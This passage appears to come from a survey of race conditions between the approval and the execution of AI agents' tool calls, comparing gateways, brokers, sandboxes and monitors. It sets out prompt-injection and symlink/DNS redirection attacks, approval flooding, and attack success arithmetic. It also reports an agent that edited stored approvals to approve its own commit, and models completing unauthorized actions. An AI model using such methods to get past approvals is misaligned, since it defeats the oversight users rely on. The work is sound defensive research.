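| The operator of a tool server | The definition, code or endpoint behind an approved tool name | Control of the server, its package or one of its dependencies |
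| The author of a repository | Scripts and settings that the agent uses by file name | Permission to change the repository, or a user who opens one the attacker made |
| The agent itself, following injected text | Files that a later approved call will use | Text in something the agent will read |

Wei and Pu point out in *TOCTTOU Vulnerabilities in UNIX-Style File Systems* (2005) that directories only the administrator can write to are safe from file races. An agent's workspace lacks this protection because the user's editor, the build tools and the agent's own commands all write there, and any of them can change where a link points.

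An attacker who can inject text can determine the order of an agent's tool calls, so the length of the gap between them doesn't matter. Suppose a web page contains hidden instructions that make an agent edit `setup.py`, which the policy allows because the file belongs to the project. The agent then asks to run `python3 setup.py`, a command the user has approved many times. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which reviews 290 public reports of agent misuse, notes that such a request looks routine, but approving it authorizes any code in the script.

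A repository's author can sometimes act even earlier. Claude Code asks users whether they trust a project when they open it, and Rashidi describes two flaws in this step. Versions before 1.0.111 could run a project's code before the user accepted, and versions before 2.0.65 let a malicious repository extract data, including API keys, before the user answered. In both cases Claude Code acted before the check had finished, so the attacker didn't have to change anything afterwards, and the fix is to wait for the user's answer. Rashidi nonetheless likens the first flaw to a check-to-use race.

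### From microseconds to months

The shortest gaps in the table below are inside an operating system. In *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers*, Watson timed sandboxes that, like Janus, checked system calls before the kernel carried them out. Wei and Pu studied ordinary Unix programs that checked a path and then used it.

SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington analysis of recorded coding-agent sessions, reports how long models spend generating each step and how long people take between requests. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) measured how long people took to review agents' pull requests (proposed code changes).

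| Start of the gap | End of the gap | Length | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sandbox reads a system call's arguments | The kernel reads them | About 2 to 5 microseconds in one sandbox, over 130 in another | Watson |
| A Unix program checks a path | The program uses the path | Milliseconds | Wei and Pu |
| An agent makes a tool call | It makes the next one | 1.7 seconds on average in a simulated Slack workspace | *Mind the Gap* |
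| A coding model starts generating a step | It finishes the step | Median 4.6 seconds; one in ten takes over 21 seconds | SyFI TraceLab |
| A coding agent finishes a reply | The user sends another request | Median 1.4 minutes; one in a hundred takes over 11 hours | SyFI TraceLab |
| An agent opens a pull request | A person reviews it | Median 3.9 hours for a reviewer's early reviews, 13.5 hours for later ones | *Habituation at the Gate* |

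The pause between two tool calls is therefore about a million times as long as the shortest gap Watson measured. Watson gave the sandbox figures in processor cycles, which the table converts to time using the test machine's speed of 3.2 GHz.

Of these measurements, the closest to the interval between a gateway's approval and a tool server's lookup comes from OpenAI's coding agent Codex, though none matches that interval exactly. SyFI TraceLab compared the total duration of 338,000 tool calls with the time the tools spent running and found an average difference of about 1.4 seconds. The difference was much smaller for most calls but very large for a few, possibly because those calls waited for permission.

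The two human figures also only approximate how long an approval prompt stays open. That wait is part of the gap if the gateway looked up the reference when it created the prompt. If a user leaves the prompt open for an hour over lunch, any process in the workspace has that hour to change where the link points.

*Habituation at the Gate* also found that experienced reviewers' approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the share of reviews that requested changes halved to 5.6%. Fatigue or better code could explain this.

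Approvals of MCP servers often have no end date, so measuring how often something changes during an approval is more useful than measuring the length of the gap. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, tracked the official MCP registry for 89 days and found that 11.9% of entries changed within 30 days, compared with 3.3% for the short server descriptions in those entries.

Kraishan found that 51.1% of servers with more than one version had changed their description, packages or endpoints between versions. Among the servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days. This is compatible with Bharti's finding that about three-quarters of servers never changed, because the servers that do change tend to change early and repeatedly. A company that waits a few weeks before reviewing a new server would avoid many repeat reviews.

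Both studies measured what the registry publishes, which may stay the same while a tool's behaviour changes. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly tested 59 tools from 16 published MCP servers over eleven weeks. Seven began to respond differently even though the researchers had pinned the servers' versions, three of them after a reinstallation of the same versions. Different responses aren't necessarily harmful, but they show that a version number can be an incomplete record of what someone approved.

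### Races between an agent's own steps

In August 2025 Lilienthal and Hong published *Mind the Gap*, which introduced TOCTOU-Bench, a set of tasks for studying the gap between an agent's tool calls. They started with 97 simulated tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark covering banking, travel, Slack and office work. After removing prompt-injection tasks and tasks with fewer than two tool calls, they had 66 left.

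They then labelled each task by hand. A task counted as vulnerable if one call read something, such as a calendar, and a later call relied on it being unchanged. By this definition, 56 of the 66 tasks were vulnerable.

The label "vulnerable" means only that a change at the wrong moment could mislead the agent. A task in which an agent checks that Tuesday is free and then books a meeting counts as vulnerable, even if the worst likely result is a double booking. The labelling involved no attacks, and the benchmark has no gateway whose approval could become outdated.

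Lilienthal and Hong tested three defences with GPT-4o as the agent's model:

- **Rewriting the user's request** to discourage risky sequences reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- **Monitoring the sequence of calls** detected 25% of the vulnerable tasks in AgentDojo's reference sequences, but only 14% in the sequences that the agent planned itself. GPT-4o had decided in advance which pairs of tools were risky, using only the tools' descriptions.
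- **Fusing two tools into one** cut the average gap between the calls from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

With all three defences, 8% of executed trajectories (the sequences of calls the agent actually made) contained a vulnerability, down from 12%. On 66 tasks, that is a drop from about eight trajectories to about five, which is too small to be strong evidence that the defences work.

It is also unclear why the starting figure was only 12% when the hand labels marked 55 of the 66 plans as vulnerable. Twelve percent of 66 is about eight, and so is 14% of 56, the monitor's detection rate applied to the vulnerable tasks, so the 12% may be the share that the monitor detected. If so, the real share was much higher before and after. The timing result is more convincing because it doesn't depend on the labels being right.

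### When a web page changes before the click

A browser agent can have a gap within a single step because it looks at a page, spends several seconds choosing an action, and then acts on the page, which may have changed by then. On the Forbes homepage, for example, an advertisement can load over the link the agent has decided to click.

In March 2026, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten open-source agents on nine pages of their own and five real websites. The 14 cases covered three kinds of change:

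- The layout changes, as when a pop-up covers a button or a carousel moves to another advertisement.
- A value changes, as when a ticket rises from $500 to $700 after the agent has decided to buy it for at most $600.
- Something expires, such as a one-time password.

All ten agents failed every case in which a value changed or something expired. Seven also failed all five layout cases. Overall, the agents failed in 125 of 140 combinations of agent and case, or 89%.

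The three agents that passed the layout cases selected elements by their identity in the page's structure, whereas agents that clicked at screen coordinates failed. A coordinate is also a reference, and it refers to whatever the page displays there when the agent clicks. If an element disappears, selecting it by identity usually fails, but clicking its old coordinates may activate something else.

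The 89% failure rate overstates the security risk because it includes cases in which ordinary delay counts as a vulnerability. In one case, an agent failed if it reported a share price that had changed since it read the page. Almost any agent that takes several seconds to answer will sometimes do this, even when nobody is attacking it.

Jiang and colleagues' defence records changes while the model is choosing an action. Just before the agent acts, a validator checks the record and, if it finds any changes, cancels the action and alerts the user. They added this to OpenAI's sample browser agent and ran each of 14 cases ten times. The agent failed at least once in every case without the defence and never failed with it. A warning in the system prompt made no difference. The defence added less than 0.05 seconds to each step.

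These results count a cancelled action as a success, even though the agent has not completed its task. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless changes, such as new advertisements, can cause unnecessary pauses. A hostile website could also keep changing its page to stop the agent from ever finishing.

The defence also leaves a gap of about 0.13 seconds between the last check and the action. Jiang and colleagues tested whether an attacker could use this gap by scheduling page changes to fall within it. The attack succeeded in 2 of 1,000 trials when the change always came at the same time, and in 3 of 1,000 when its timing was random. They suggest that browsers could close the gap by accepting an action with a condition, and carrying out the action only if the condition still holds.

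### Why a shorter gap is still open

A success rate of 0.3% is low for a single attempt, but an attacker may be able to try many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

For p = 1% and k = 500, this is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3%.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts |
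|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.3% |
| 0.3% | 3.0% | 26.0% | 77.7% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% |

An attacker with a process in a coding agent's workspace could plausibly get hundreds of attempts to exploit the gap. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reports that some users turned off approval prompts because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session, and the attacker could try to exploit each of the calls that would have triggered a prompt. A website that the agent visits once may get only one attempt.

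An attacker's chance of success per attempt depends on how long the gap is and how well the attacker can predict when it starts. In a simplified model by Jiang and colleagues, the agent's planning time is equally likely to be anywhere between a and b seconds, and a gap of w seconds follows. If w is shorter than b − a, a single well-timed change succeeds with probability at most w / (b − a). For a gap of 0.13 seconds and planning times between 10 and 15 seconds, this upper limit is 0.13 / 5, or 2.6%. The measured rates were about a tenth of that.

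Under the same formula, an attacker who can predict the planning time to within 0.13 seconds can make the change succeed every time, even though the gap is very short. When Watson attacked system-call sandboxes, one had gaps at least six times as long as another's but was not measurably easier to attack, and the attacks succeeded every time. The attacking program ran on the same machine, so the attacker could work out the timing from earlier results. On machines with one processor, the program could also lengthen the gap by making the kernel wait for the disk.

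Shortening the gap is therefore most useful against a remote attacker who can't observe the agent's timing. Watson's result is more relevant when the attacker's code runs in the same workspace as the tool server, as it could with OpenClaw's file races. ContextForge checked at registration, which left a gap so long that the attacker didn't have to predict anything.

### When attempts are not independent

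The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that no attempt affects another. If the chance varies between targets, the formula overestimates the attacker's overall chance of success. Suppose an attack succeeds 2% of the time on half of all installations and is impossible on the other half. The average chance is 1%, so the formula gives 99.3% for 500 attempts. But an attacker who makes all 500 attempts on one randomly chosen installation succeeds only about half the time.

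Bharti measured the same error in the MCP registry. On a typical day, about 1.47% of entries changed. If the days were independent, 35.8% of entries would have changed within 30 days, three times the measured 11.9%. That estimate is too high because the same servers changed repeatedly. The most active 5% accounted for 61% of all changes.

Attempts can also become more likely to succeed, because an attacker may learn the timing, as in Watson's experiments, or a person may grow tired of refusing. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested approval flooding, in which an attacker repeats a request, hoping that someone eventually accepts it. Against a simulated approver, flooding always succeeded when requests were unlimited. With limits, it succeeded 45% to 60% of the time for most approval designs tested. A limit reduces k but doesn't make the approver more likely to recognize a bad request.

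Failed attempts can also expose the attacker. The browser defence cancels the action and alerts the user if the page changes too early. If the operator blocks a website after three such alerts, an attacker whose changes all come too early gets only three attempts. At 0.3% per attempt, the chance of at least one success is about 0.9% in three attempts, compared with 77.7% in 500. A change that comes after the click raises no alert in that step, so an operator also needs to limit how often the agent retries the same action.

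## Where should the check be made: gateway, tool server or operating system?

An operator can check a tool call in a gateway that reads the call's text, in the tool server as it opens the file or connection, in a broker that itself carries out the operation, or at a barrier in the operating system or network. The gateway usually has the most information about what the user wanted, but the barrier has the most reliable information about which file or machine the call reaches.

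### One file write and one web request

Suppose a user asks an agent to correct a figure in the latest sales report and compare it with a supplier's price list. The agent sends two calls:

- A write to `reports/latest.csv`. The policy permits writes only inside `reports`.
- A request for `http://data.example.com/prices.csv`. The policy permits that host but no internal machine.

After the gateway approves the link `latest.csv` and a hostname, another process redirects the link to the payroll file, and the domain's owner changes the hostname's address to `10.0.0.5`.

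The gateway can't stop either call now, because it takes no part in what follows. Its advantage is that it can use information about the task. If the agent had tried to overwrite a budget that the user never mentioned, a gateway with access to the user's request could have refused the call, even if the budget was in the permitted folder.

A tool server stops both calls if its developer wrote it carefully. It opens the file relative to a descriptor for `reports`, so the redirected link fails, and it connects only to an address that it has checked. But if the link had pointed to the October report, the server would probably have overwritten that report, because it is also in the permitted folder and the server has no record of which report the user meant.

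A broker resolves both references before it applies the policy, so it can refuse requests for the payroll file and the internal address. If the policy permits the operation, the broker performs it on the object it has already resolved, and no second program looks up the name. This works only if the agent has no other route to files and the network.

A barrier restricts the access itself. The operating system can let the tool server's process write only inside `reports`, and a firewall can block connections to internal addresses. These rules also cover scripts and libraries whose actions never appear in a tool call. But they would allow the write to the October report, because the process can write anywhere in `reports`.

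| Placement | Information it has | Write redirected to payroll | Request redirected to `10.0.0.5` | What it may wrongly allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | The user, tool and arguments, and perhaps the task | Approves it | Approves it | Any referent behind an approved name |
| Tool server | The call and the opened file or connection | Refuses it if it checks while opening | Refuses it if it pins the address | Another file in the permitted folder |
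| Broker | The call, the policy and the resolved object | Refuses it | Refuses it if it decides on the address | Access by a route that avoids the broker |
| Barrier | The process, the file and the network address | Refuses it | Refuses it | Anything within the process's standing permissions |

The barrier is a sensible place for limits that never depend on the task, such as "no payroll files". Questions such as which report to change depend on the task, so they need a check with access to the user's request.

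Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, draw a similar contrast for coding agents between a guard on the proposed call and a sandbox, each of which has information the other lacks. For a file write, the guard has the path argument, while the sandbox applies the permissions of the mounted folder. For a web request, the guard has the service's name and the message body, while the sandbox has only the connection's destination.

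Another test used a write to a protected file under another name. The guard let the write through, but the sandbox's write restrictions stopped it in every configuration that included the sandbox. The test covered only one such attack, run twice per configuration, so it doesn't measure how often this difference matters.

### What a hash of the approved call protects

IntentFlow, a mediator by Ameur and colleagues, hashes each approved call and checks the hash just before execution. The hash covers the tool's name and all its arguments, so IntentFlow blocks the call if the recipient, path or tool has changed since approval.

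*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 advisories about approvals in Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In one OpenClaw case, a user approved an exact command, and OpenClaw later accepted the same program with different arguments. A hash of the complete call would have exposed the difference.

But the hash covers only the text. Here is what happens if someone redirects the symlink between the two calculations:

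| Moment | Arguments hashed | Hash | File behind the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | `{"path":"reports/latest.csv"}` | H | The November sales report |
| Just before execution | `{"path":"reports/latest.csv"}` | H | The payroll file |

The two hashes are equal because their inputs are equal. Ameur and colleagues write that the second calculation prevents time-of-check to time-of-use changes. It prevents changes to the arguments, but not changes to what the arguments refer to.

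In 5 of the 17 advisories, something the approval depended on had changed, such as the contents of an approved script or the target of a symlink. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the product did something the approval didn't cover. Checking again just before execution would therefore not be enough in most of these cases, because the approval also has to describe the whole operation.

Agent products differ in what they check at execution. According to Santos-Grueiro, OpenAI's Agents SDK ties a decision to the call's identifier and a fingerprint of its arguments. LangChain's approval component and the OpenHands SDK, two toolkits for building agents, run an approved call without rereading the approval or any outside state. According to its documentation, Claude Code rechecks where a path resolves when it opens a file.

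A stronger fingerprint would also cover the resolved object, for example the file's device and inode numbers. In Commey's tests in *Names Are Not Objects*, two more attacks succeeded when approvals were tied only to the exact request than when they also covered the object. In one, a reviewer approved reading a test certificate through a link, and the agent then pointed the link at a file of passwords. In the other, the agent added a file to a commit after the reviewer had approved it.

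### A broker that decides on objects

Commey's Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC) is a broker for coding agents on macOS. Its threat model assumes that prompt injection has already succeeded completely. The attacker controls the model, the agent's software and any code the agent runs. The attacker also knows the policy and may have planted files in the workspace beforehand. ZTAC trusts the operating system and its sandbox, the broker, the operator who writes the policy and the person who reviews requests.

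The agent runs in a sandbox called a cell. It can't read the contents of its own workspace, open a network connection or start a program. It can only send signed requests to the broker through a local socket. The broker checks the signature, resolves the request, decides whether to allow it, asks a reviewer if necessary, carries out the operation and records the result.

When a tool call names a file, the broker follows every symlink and applies the policy to the resulting path, which in the sales example is `reports/archive/2026-11.csv`, not `reports/latest.csv`. It then walks the resolved path from the workspace's descriptor and refuses any symlink it meets. Redirecting `latest.csv` after the decision has no effect, because the broker doesn't use that link again. When reading, it also compares the opened file's inode with the one it recorded. A file with several hard links needs a reviewer's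 approval, since its other names might fall under stricter rules.

A command is harder to resolve than a path, because its text doesn't show every file the program will open. The broker maps each program name to an executable it chose at start-up. For git, it permits only listed subcommands, refuses options that could write files, run programs or select another repository, and fixes the repository's location so git can't pick another.

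The broker also runs each program in a sandbox whose file rules it generates from the same policy. A Python script that tries to open a protected file is therefore subject to the same rule as a direct request from the agent. If the rule requires a reviewer's approval, the sandbox refuses access, because a running script can't request approval. Programs in the sandbox also can't use the network or start other programs.

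**Web requests.** The broker parses each URL only once and bases its decision on the scheme, host and port. It follows a redirect only if the agent could have requested the new URL without approval.

A reviewer who is asked to approve a tool call sees the resolved operation. If the agent asks to read `config.txt` and that name is a link to `.env`, the reviewer sees a request to read `.env`. The approval applies to one agent, one set of arguments and one resolved object, and it can be used once, within ten minutes. When the agent presents the approval, the broker resolves the request again and refuses it if the object has changed. For a commit, the object includes the current revision, the branch and the staged files.

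### How ZTAC performed

Commey ran 74 scripted attacks against ZTAC and four simpler configurations. An attack counted as successful only if it achieved its goal, such as changing a file or getting a secret to a listening service. The tests also included 46 ordinary operations and 7 longer workflows.

| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded | Held for review | Blocked | Operations completed | Workflows completed |
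|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access to tools | 74 | 0 | 0 | 46 of 46 | 7 of 7 |
| List of permitted tools | 66 | 0 | 8 | 46 of 46 | 7 of 7 |
| The same list, with commands sandboxed | 56 | 0 | 18 | 46 of 46 | 7 of 7 |
| ZTAC's broker, without the cell | 12 | 13 | 49 | 43 of 46 | 4 of 7 |
| Full ZTAC | 2 | 14 | 58 | 43 of 46 | 4 of 7 |

The fourth row shows why a broker needs a barrier around the agent. All ten attacks that bypassed the broker succeeded without the cell, and none succeeded with it. In one of them, the agent edited the stored approvals to approve its own commit. The two attacks that defeated full ZTAC both disguised a secret and sent it to a service the policy permitted.

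The suite included replays of ten publicly disclosed incidents. All ten worked against the list of permitted tools, and six still worked when commands ran in a sandbox. ZTAC blocked seven and held three for review.

The 14 held attacks are a weaker result than the 58 blocked ones, because a reviewer still has to refuse them. If the reviewer approved every request, up to 16 of the 74 attacks could succeed. The tests used simulated reviewers and didn't measure how well people judge such requests.

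Removing one defence at a time showed what each contributed. Five more attacks succeeded when the broker classified the requested name instead of the resolved object. Seven more succeeded when the command sandbox did not enforce the policy's file rules. Checking the agent's direct file requests is therefore not enough if the agent can also run a script that opens files.

For a request that did no work, the broker added a median of 4.0 milliseconds. Authentication took about 3.6 milliseconds of that, mostly to save a record to disk so that nobody could replay the request. Resolution and the policy decision took 0.012 milliseconds. The tested programs took 8.5 to 18.4 milliseconds longer with ZTAC than without it. These delays are small compared with the seconds a model takes for each step. However, the broker handles one request at a time, so a long-running command delays every other agent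 that shares it.

The loss of functionality is larger. Builds that start other programs failed, and so did creating a Python virtual environment and committing all tracked changes with one command. Many software projects need at least one of these operations.

### What ZTAC leaves open

ZTAC would have stopped the redirected file write in the example but not the redirected web request. It matches web destinations by hostname and doesn't pin the IP address, so a request to a permitted hostname that resolves to `10.0.0.5` would reach that machine.

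File writes also depend on what other programs are doing. The broker uses one system call to compare the existing directory entry with the one it approved, and another to replace it. No program started by the agent can run between the two calls, but the developer's own editor can. The broker also identifies programs and working directories by path, without holding descriptors for them.

For git, the state recorded with an approval is complete only for commits of staged files. It leaves out some branches and the working files, so an approved merge or reset may not act on exactly what the reviewer saw. Files that other tools run later, such as an editor's task file, need a rule for each kind of file, and files run by an unlisted tool aren't covered.

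The evaluation used one small Python project and a set of attacks written for the study. While building ZTAC, Commey found eight flaws in it, seven of which were gaps between a name and the object it referred to. In one, the file-reading program resolved the path correctly but then opened the resulting text with protection only for its last component, so someone could swap a directory higher up. ZTAC was designed to prevent such mistakes, so finding them there suggests that others remain.

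*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) describes ActiveSecHarness, which pins addresses. For files, it resolves the canonical path, confines it to the workspace and uses the `O_NOFOLLOW` flag. If it opens the whole path in one call, it has the same weakness that Commey found in ZTAC's file reader.

ActiveSecHarness blocked 124 of 132 attack cases before its developers added five rules for cases it had missed, and all 132 afterwards. The first result is the better estimate of how it would handle new attacks. ActiveSecHarness refused none of 120 ordinary calls and took a median of 31.5 microseconds per decision. However, Hegelich and colleagues tested its decisions on prepared descriptions of calls, so the results don't show whether pinning works when a hostile DNS server changes its answer, or whether the path check withstands a directory swap.

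### Adding the task to a low-level check

The same file access can be right for one task and wrong for another. If a user asks an agent to add a folder to the command search path, the agent has to edit the shell's start-up file. If the user asks it to correct a README, the same edit is suspicious, even though the kernel receives the same request in both cases.

*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) intercepts the system calls that a tool makes and refuses harmful ones before the kernel executes them. When its standing rules and earlier decisions don't cover a call, it asks a language model to judge whether the access is safe and necessary. Along with the requested file or web address, the model receives information that a low-level check would otherwise lack: the user's task, the agent's tool call and the agent's stated reason.

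In one test, a tool advertised as a checker for code changes also tried to delete a system file. The tool call looked harmless, so a gateway would have no basis for blocking it. AgentBouncer blocked only the deletion, and the agent finished its work.

AgentBouncer reduced the success rate of 340 attacks from 99.41% to 10.59%. The agent solved about as many ordinary programming tasks as before (72.94%, compared with 71.47%), and AgentBouncer caused 0.25% of harmless tool calls to fail. It added 47 seconds to an average task because it consulted a model, though it did so for fewer than 8 of about 28,000 decisions per task.

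When Joos and Pradel removed the model and refused everything outside the standing rules, no attack succeeded, but the agent solved only 8.24% of its tasks. Broader rules would have allowed more work, but also some accesses that are harmless in one task and harmful in another. This is good evidence that fixed rules alone are a poor fit for open-ended work.

Even a system call may contain too little information. When a program opens a connection, the kernel receives only an IP address and a port, so downloading a package and leaking a password can look alike. AgentBouncer therefore sends web traffic through a proxy that can read the full URL and body. However, AgentBouncer doesn't show the model what a program writes to a file, and 5 of 20 attacks that added harmful code to the shell's start-up file succeeded.

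AgentBouncer's decisions can also become outdated. It keeps each one for the rest of the task, so if an allowed script later changes, the new version can start without another decision. AgentBouncer still checks any new kinds of access that the changed script attempts. Any monitor that runs as a separate process also carries the risk that the kernel will use a different path from the one the monitor checked, which is how Janus failed.

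If the model sees the task, an attacker can use the task to influence it. Attacks that placed instructions in the user's task succeeded 14.12% of the time, twice as often as the other attacks.

IntentFlow shows that a gateway can stop many attacks if it has good information about the task. It turns the user's request into a list of permitted values, so "my manager" becomes one e-mail address. If the agent instead chooses the legal team's address from the company directory, the address is wrong even though its source is trusted. A check based only on sources allowed all 50 attacks of this kind, and IntentFlow allowed none. On a broader set of 200 attacks, 50.5% succeeded with the source check and 12.0% with IntentFlow.

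Ameur and colleagues gave the mediator correct lists of what users had authorized and correct labels for hostile documents. The results therefore show what a gateway can achieve when it has correct information about the task, which is harder to get in practice. IntentFlow also accepts a path that the user names based on its text, so it would approve `reports/latest.csv` wherever the link led.

### Passing the approval to the program that acts

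If one program interprets the task and another opens the file, the first must pass its approval to the second without broadening it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system records this correctly but issues a credential that permits sending mail in general. The mail server then accepts a message to Bob, because the credential is valid and doesn't restrict recipients.

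They express the requirement as a condition on sets. Let P be the approved policy and M(P) the credentials and checks that implement it. In simplified form:

effects(M(P)) ⊆ allowed(P)

The implementation must allow only what the policy permits. Checking this requires describing both in the same terms. A policy might refer to "the November report" while a tool call contains a path, so the path has to be resolved before the two can be compared. If that resolution is wrong or out of date, the implementation can appear to comply with the policy when it doesn't.

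On one machine, the approving program can pass the object itself. It opens the file, checks it and sends the open descriptor to the tool server through a local socket. The server can then read that file without permission to open any others. The descriptor is a capability, a token that identifies an object and gives the right to use it. Garfinkel took a related approach in Ostia, a 2004 successor to Janus, in which a trusted program made sensitive system calls on behalf of the confined one.

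A descriptor is useful only on the machine where the file is open. For a service elsewhere, Santos-Grueiro proposes a reservation:

1. The approval service confirms that the approval is still valid. It issues a reservation that names the exact operation, its target, a hash of the content and the target's current version.
2. The reservation includes an expiry time and a number that works once.
3. The service that holds the resource checks the reservation, marks the number as used and makes the change, all in one indivisible step.

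If the target has a new version or the request differs in any detail, the service refuses. The checking software added less than a millisecond on average to operations that took about 50 milliseconds.

The check and the action must happen in a single step. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) sets a similar condition for its single-use permits. Either a trusted broker must check the permit and cause the effect in one transaction, or the recipient must redeem the permit before acting. A gateway that checked a permit and then forwarded an ordinary request would reopen the gap between the check and the action.

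A reservation may remain valid for a short time after someone withdraws the approval, until it expires. It also protects only the facts that the policy lists. Santos-Grueiro treats a path's resolution as an outside fact that needs its own current evidence, so a policy that lists only the path doesn't cover what the path points to.

Asking the agent to notice changes is not a substitute. Santos-Grueiro gave models tasks in which the approval, or something it depended on, changed partway through. Without a notice, GPT-5.6 Sol completed an unauthorized action in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. With a timely notice, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one run and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in none. The models mostly obeyed the rule when they knew about the change, but they needed the system to tell them about it.

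### When someone else runs the server

An operator can restrict which third-party remote server an agent contacts, but not what that server does next. The operator can't open the server's files, inspect its sandbox or control its DNS lookups. If the server fetches a web page for the agent, the connection starts on the server's network and doesn't pass through the operator's firewall.

Some remote services let a caller specify an object by a permanent identifier and version, and refuse the request if the version has changed. This prevents an approved edit from being applied to a newer version of a document. The version check doesn't detect withdrawn permission, because a user can withdraw it without changing the document. Reservations would handle both changed documents and withdrawn permission, but only if the provider supports them.

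The server must be trusted even when the monitor is backed by mathematical proof. *Agenra* (2026) describes a monitor whose core has computer-checked proofs, but its guarantees assume that each tool performs only the effects it declares. If someone compromises a company directory, the monitor can follow its rules correctly and still approve a message to the wrong address.

Zhou and Zhang suggest that tools publish effect contracts, which would list the resources a tool may use, the data it may send and who may receive it. A gateway could compare the contract with the policy before each call. But the gateway would miss any effects the contract omitted, and a provider could change the program without updating the contract. For a remote server, the gateway would have to trust the contract.

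Cancelling an approval is also difficult once the request has been sent. Withdrawing the agent's credential doesn't stop a server that has already accepted the request. If the connection times out, the operator may not know whether the server acted, and retrying could repeat the action, for example by placing a second order. Only the server can report what happened or detect a duplicate request.

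A provider that wanted to help would still need to do substantial work. *CONTINUITY* (2026) describes a prototype that rechecks permissions at the moment of action, but it keeps its records in memory, where it is easy to combine the check and the change in one indivisible step. Real services run on many machines that can fail separately, so each service needs its own way to combine the two. The provider would also need to add the same check to every other route to the action, such as a browser session or a direct connection from a script.

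Until providers offer this, the operator's best control is a narrow credential. For example, an agent that needs to update one report can use an account that can access only that report.
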